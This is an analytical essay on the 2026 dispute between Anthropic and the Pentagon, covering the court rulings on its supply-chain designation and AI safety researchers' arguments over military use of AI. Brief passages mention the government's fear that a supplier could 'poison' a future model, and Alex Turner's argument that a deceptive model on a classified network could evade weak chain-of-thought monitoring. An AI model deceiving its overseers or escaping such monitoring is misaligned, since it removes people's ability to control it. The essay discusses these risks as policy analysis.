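Forecast International's *Anthropic and the U.S. DoD* (2026) compared the dispute to Google's Maven protests as early as February, and noted that the technology now in dispute was far more powerful than anything planned for Project Maven. Google's staff had opposed the work itself, whereas Anthropic's management wanted the work and objected to two uses. It had accepted Claude's use in a targeting system, which most of the 2018 protesters would surely have rejected.

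Judge Lin's long account of the dispute describes no protest by Anthropic's own employees, though staff at OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting the company. The government also reacted much more harshly to Anthropic than it had to Google. Google had stayed free to seek other Pentagon work, but when Anthropic offered an orderly exit, Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from dealing with the company.

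### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. Judge Lin, in San Francisco, reviewed the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted on 27 February and the designation under section 3252, a procurement provision that grew out of a law Congress passed after concerns in 2010 about attacks on Pentagon networks. Hegseth made the other designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, may review actions under that law.

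| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by 2-1 (25 September) |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
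| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come before the designation | Could come afterwards |

Judge Lin held that section 3252 deals with covert acts and hacking, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. The government had also changed its account of the danger during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. When it became clear that the company had no such access, the government argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it, and that many other suppliers could try the same thing.

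She also found procedural failures. The law requires Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, and he had not done so. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all business with Anthropic. On free speech, Lin relied partly on Michael's memo, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation. She concluded that the government had retaliated against a critic, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

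In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reached the opposite result under the 2018 Act. He reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once blocked government users' requests, and that the dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Anthropic's good intentions made no difference on this reading of "manipulate", because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", he wrote in a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes. He answered the argument that Anthropic had no kill switch by saying that the company shapes each new version of Claude and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes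 his concern that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

The wording of the two laws explains much of the disagreement, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the wording does not explain why the judges disagreed about the government's motive. Lin's account of the motive seems more convincing. The majority's view fits the order of events, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and the government acted only when the company refused the contract term. But Anthropic had worked under the same prohibitions for two years without trouble, and Michael was still trying to close a deal the day after Hegseth signed the determination. Lin was also reviewing the February posts as government actions in their own right, and in them Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's politics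 and ideology.

The majority's reading of the 2018 Act could also apply to other AI companies. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas's opinion, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true of every frontier model, and other companies also train their models to refuse requests. If OpenAI controls its safety filters as it says, it has more power over a running system than Anthropic had.

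Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar point in her dissent, writing that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". In her view, the word "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, so the law would not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

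### The request for a rehearing and the removal of Claude

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when nobody shows hostility or a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements suggest it had other threats in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

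Lin suspended the other measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act, which has stayed in force. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with concerns about the government's actions.

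The 180-day period for removing Claude ended at the beginning of September, but it is unclear how much of the work the Pentagon has finished. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began to remove Claude. However, the government argued before Judge Lin that it had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts. Meanwhile, some agencies were adopting newer Anthropic technology. The Pentagon's National Security Agency began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April, according to news reports that Judge Lin cites.

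## What AI safety researchers have argued about military work

AI safety researchers were arguing about Anthropic's military work well before the Pentagon turned against the company. Many of them entered the field because they fear that advanced AI could escape human control or help someone kill huge numbers of people. Researchers who share this fear disagree about whether AI companies should sell to militaries. Some see it as a reason to work closely with the US government, while others see it as a reason to keep models off networks that outsiders cannot monitor.

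### The case for working with the government

In November 2024 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, defended the company's partnership with Palantir in a short post, which he disclosed he had shown to Anthropic first. He mainly argued that the US government matters too much to catastrophic risk to ignore, and that shutting it out of AI is "not a viable strategy". He also warned against "Everything-Bagel AI Safety", adapting the columnist Ezra Klein's complaint about liberal projects that take on too many goals. He thought a company that tries to rule out every possible government misuse may lose sight of catastrophic risk.

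Hubinger called intelligence analysis "definitely fine" and said a company should think very carefully before crossing certain lines, which he did not name. Another Anthropic employee checked internally and told readers that selected agencies could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, but that the bans on weapons, disinformation, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations remained.

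One critic asked how long Hubinger had spent studying the record of US intelligence agencies, and what future event would change his mind. The critic asked, for example, whether it would change if Claude drew up a list of union sympathisers and the US passed it to a friendly dictator, who had the people on it killed. The challenge is fair, because the argument that the government is important would justify almost any contract unless someone sets a limit on it.

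Another reader said that nobody should treat a usage policy as a commitment, and expected Anthropic to allow weapons work once the work paid well enough. This was partly right. By January 2026, Anthropic's rules for national security customers allowed offensive cyber operations, and Claude was running inside the Maven Smart System. But Anthropic then risked billions of dollars to keep its last two prohibitions, which nobody would have expected from a company acting only for money.

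The replies also disagreed about whether military work makes AI itself more dangerous. One reader thought it probably would if models were trained to kill people. A frequent critic of Anthropic sided with Hubinger because he did not think catastrophic risk came from military technology or intelligence analysis at all.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further than Hubinger. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he writes of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat autocratic adversaries. The usual objection is that each side's attempt to stay ahead gives the other a reason to hurry. A scholar quoted in Fudan Development Institute's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* warned that the Pentagon's push could fuel a global arms race. Amodei's supporters can answer that China's military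 will not wait for American companies. Researchers linked to it had already built a tool on Meta's Llama before Meta opened the model to US defence agencies. This is a reason to supply some military AI, but it does not show that the US needs AI for every use the Pentagon requests.

### The case for keeping general-purpose models out of targeting

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who had criticised the July 2025 contracts, thinks the models are not good enough for military work. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) criticises policymakers for worrying about AI helping someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon while armies were already using AI for surveillance and targeting. It cites Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems used in Gaza that relied on error-prone personal data and, it argues, contributed to many civilian deaths. Those systems were not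 general-purpose models, but commercial models also absorb personal data in training, and attackers can extract some of it just by querying them. The paper concludes that military systems may have to be kept entirely separate from commercial models.

Khlaaf also argues that AI companies have changed what "safety" means. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers need to know how much risk society will accept from a particular system. They then write a document called a safety case, which sets out evidence that the system stays below that limit. One common scale has four levels, from the lowest, where a protective function may fail up to 10 percent of the times it is needed, to the highest, where it may fail no more than 0.01 percent of the time.

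Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, say AI companies have borrowed terms from safety engineering without the limits on their use. In their reading, Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to set targets, although a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target already agreed. They also object to general benchmarks, because a high score on puzzles is little evidence that a model can identify a military target. Aviation regulators, by comparison, approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no test can certify a "generic" vehicle for every use.

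Khlaaf told Democracy Now! about an Associated Press investigation of the Israeli military's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic. She said a model confused a word like "payment" with "payload", and people ended up on a target list. In a statement for AI Now, she also wrote that generative models are often only about 50 percent accurate. Accuracy depends so much on the task that a single figure is not very informative, and the models have improved greatly since her 2024 and 2025 papers. Her point about testing has held up better. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that language models helped to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, and calls for tests under the conditions in which forces actually use them. Human review might catch the errors, but *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds it unclear how much human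 oversight there was in Iran.

One objection to refusing military work is that other suppliers will do it, perhaps with worse models. This is a problem for a company that hopes its refusal will keep AI out of targeting, but less so for Khlaaf, who wants the military to hold every supplier to the same standard. She thinks the debate over companies' "red lines" distracts from accuracy. Her proposal depends on the Pentagon being willing to enforce that standard, and by her account, its task force for evaluating such models was replaced by a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

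### Alex Turner's campaign for enforceable limits

As a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Alex Turner wanted Google's military work to be governed by a contract with limits that Google could enforce, rather than asking the company to refuse all such work. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes how he tried to get such a contract and failed. Much of his account rests on his word, because he summarises private conversations only briefly and warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions. None of the people he criticises appears to have answered him publicly.

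The campaign began in January 2026, after federal officers killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis and Turner wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security. He turned to military AI as the Pentagon began pressing companies for unrestricted contracts. He thought Google's executives had learned to withstand petitions and would not change course even if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned, but that one irreplaceable person might persuade them. He settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner worried that management could break up a larger group by offering its members retention bonuses.

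On 25 February, two days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, Turner was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He asked two of the field's most prominent scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, to speak out. Bengio's office declined without giving a reason. Russell, who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, agreed to try. On stage, he called the Pentagon's threats an "extortion racket" and said the association would probably poll its members about supporting Anthropic. He said it seemed to be up to Google and OpenAI whether they took the same stand. The poll never happened. Turner says the association's interim director gave him several reasons, including that Anthropic had by then announced its refusal.

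At Google, about 250 employees signed Turner's petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed basic red lines. The petition left out the surveillance of foreigners to improve its chances, a concession Turner now regrets. In March Dean signed the court brief supporting Anthropic, as Turner and others had encouraged him to do.

Turner also took holiday to write a 25-page contract proposal, which experts in military and surveillance law reviewed. It had two standards:

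- **Use of force:** Google's AI could not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets without appropriate human control over each attack. Defences against incoming munitions were exempt.
- **Profiling:** the AI could not turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals who were not already specific subjects of investigation, whatever their nationality.

A neutral auditor would check how the military used the AI in targeting. If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask for the legal memoranda behind the intended uses and turn down any uses that failed its standards. A seven-person review body under the chief scientist would advise on contracts. Management could overrule the body, but a yearly report to Google's AI staff would record that it had. This design is cleverer than the 2018 AI Principles, which Google could drop without explaining why.

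Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that he lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner wrote to Demis Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Turner says they never evaluated the proposal. Google's deal became public in late April, with limits that experts considered unenforceable, and Turner resigned.

Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but he argues that Google could then have walked away. He adds that if Google had shown some independence earlier, it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google could have walked away, though it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Turner's claim about a coalition is a guess. One reader of his essay thought it was a mistake to mix AI safety with the politics of immigration, which could put off people who would otherwise oppose military AI.

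Turner's belief that Dean could have stopped the deal is equally hard to test. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Dean went further than almost anyone else, and blames Hassabis more for insisting that DeepMind's principles had not changed. Dean left Google in August to start a company that automates scientific and engineering experiments (Ramesh, 2026, *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean leaves after 27 years*). Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with the pledge but did not claim that the Pentagon deal had caused it. In October, Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that another DeepMind engineer, Sofia Liguori, did resign over military contracts.

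Unlike Hubinger's supporters, Turner thinks military deployment increases the risk of losing control of AI. One of the best ways to catch a deceptive model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Google's staff cannot do this on a classified network, and Turner doubts the military has people trained to do it. A model trying to evade control would be weakly supervised there and have access to powerful people and systems. He hopes the military will develop the expertise, which would address much of this objection without restricting how the models are used.

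### The case for leaving the limits to elected government

Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, objects to letting suppliers police the military. He asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the armed forces. He argues that even a term as innocuous as "you cannot target innocent civilians" requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. If the term is in a supplier's contract, the supplier gets a say in those decisions.

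Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, responds to this argument in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026). He agrees that a government may prefer a supplier with fewer conditions and may end a contract for that reason. But he says Luckey conflates the principle that elected leaders decide national security policy with the idea that private citizens must supply whatever those leaders want, on the government's terms, or face ruin. He argues that democracy requires only the first. Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their AI as to say the military should use it however it wants.

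The poll is the weaker part of his reply, since public support for restrictions in general does not give Anthropic authority to write them. The distinction between refusing to sell and controlling policy is sound, but it works best when the government has other suppliers. If the military depends on one model, the supplier's refusal can determine what the military is able to do. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose a technical answer in which the state runs its own layer of rules, logs and approvals and can swap the commercial models beneath it. Their paper is purely conceptual, but it is sensible on this point, because a government that can replace a supplier has little reason to punish it.

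Wiblin also responds to the charge that people who wanted government control of AI are hypocrites for opposing it now. He says people can support public oversight without supporting every use of government power, just as someone who thinks a fire chief should be able to close streets can still object when the chief demands bribes to let people through. In March he also disputed the claim that Anthropic was naive to resist a state that would inevitably crush it, arguing that the company had a good chance in court. Anthropic won before Judge Lin but lost in the D.C. Circuit.

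Many people on both sides could accept limits set by Congress. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), issued on the day of the Pentagon's deadline, the institute's chair called on lawmakers to write the two red lines into law and said that people's rights should not depend on a company's internal policy. More than two dozen former defence and intelligence officials, technology policy leaders and academics asked Congress for clear rules on the same two subjects, according to Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon’s Tactics*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* finds a basis for such rules in the Geneva Conventions and the Fourth Amendment, but says that Congress still has to close loopholes.

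A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from, so no supplier could win business by accepting looser terms. It would also answer Luckey's objection, because elected representatives would have written it. Turner's proposal allowed Google to retire its own standards once Congress had passed substantial legislation. But it would be hard to get such a law passed and then obeyed. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* that "all lawful uses" offers little protection because he does not trust the current Pentagon to follow the law. If he is right, a new statute would need inspectors or courts that can see classified work.

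### Does refusal change what the military gets?

Hubinger's supporters and critics disagreed in 2024 about how much a lack of commercial models would slow military AI. One reader thought the government would build its own models, using the National Security Agency's computers. Another thought bureaucracy and exclusive deals with older contractors could delay military AI by two years or more.

Anthropic's refusal had no effect in the first days. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) noted that the military reportedly used Claude to attack Iran despite Trump's order. Other companies soon took on the work, but replacing Claude was expected to take months. Alexander had heard that the military already had xAI's Grok on classified systems but wanted something better. A refusal by one company seems to cause a delay, as Google's did in 2018, and the delay gets shorter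 as more companies offer models of similar quality. The leading companies have never tried refusing jointly, so Turner's hope for a coalition remains untested.

### Can a supplier detect a breach on a classified network?

Anthropic could not see how the military was using Claude, which is why Amodei did not know whether it had been used in the Minab strike. Google told staff that it was providing only "API access", which usually means that a customer sends requests to the company's servers. Turner suspects that the servers are inside the military's own network, where Google could not see any of the military's use.

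Alexander suggests that secrecy might also help a supplier. If the Pentagon ordered Anthropic to do something the contract forbade, Anthropic could refuse, and the Pentagon would find it hard to sue over a classified matter. But Anthropic can only refuse if the Pentagon has to ask, and the Pentagon usually doesn't have to once it has a working copy of the model.

A contract could let the supplier or an auditor see how an agency uses a model. In 2024, one of Hubinger's readers suggested that a few Anthropic employees should be able to inspect how agencies used Claude. OpenAI says its security-cleared staff now work alongside the government's, which is the closest thing to a test of this idea. Outsiders do not know how much OpenAI's staff can see or what they could do about a breach.

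### Does taking part buy influence?

Hassabis once tried to secure a semi-independent structure for DeepMind. After Google refused, he decided that being "at the table" and earning trust would achieve more, and he has argued for this approach. Turner replies that the classified deal was its clearest test and produced no binding limit.

Some evidence supports Hassabis. Bloomberg reported that Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for autonomous drone swarms in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, although the company officially cited a lack of resources. The New York Times reported in March that the Google signatures on the brief supporting Anthropic had made some officials more wary of relying on Google. Insiders can evidently affect which projects their company joins and how much the Pentagon trusts it. Neither case shows a company changing how the Pentagon uses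 a model it already has.

Anthropic came closest to that kind of influence. It kept its two prohibitions in force from the Palantir partnership of November 2024 until the break in February 2026. At that point the Pentagon still had no good substitute for Claude on its classified networks. Emil Michael has since said the Pentagon will "never again" depend on a single AI provider, which would take away much of the bargaining power Anthropic had.
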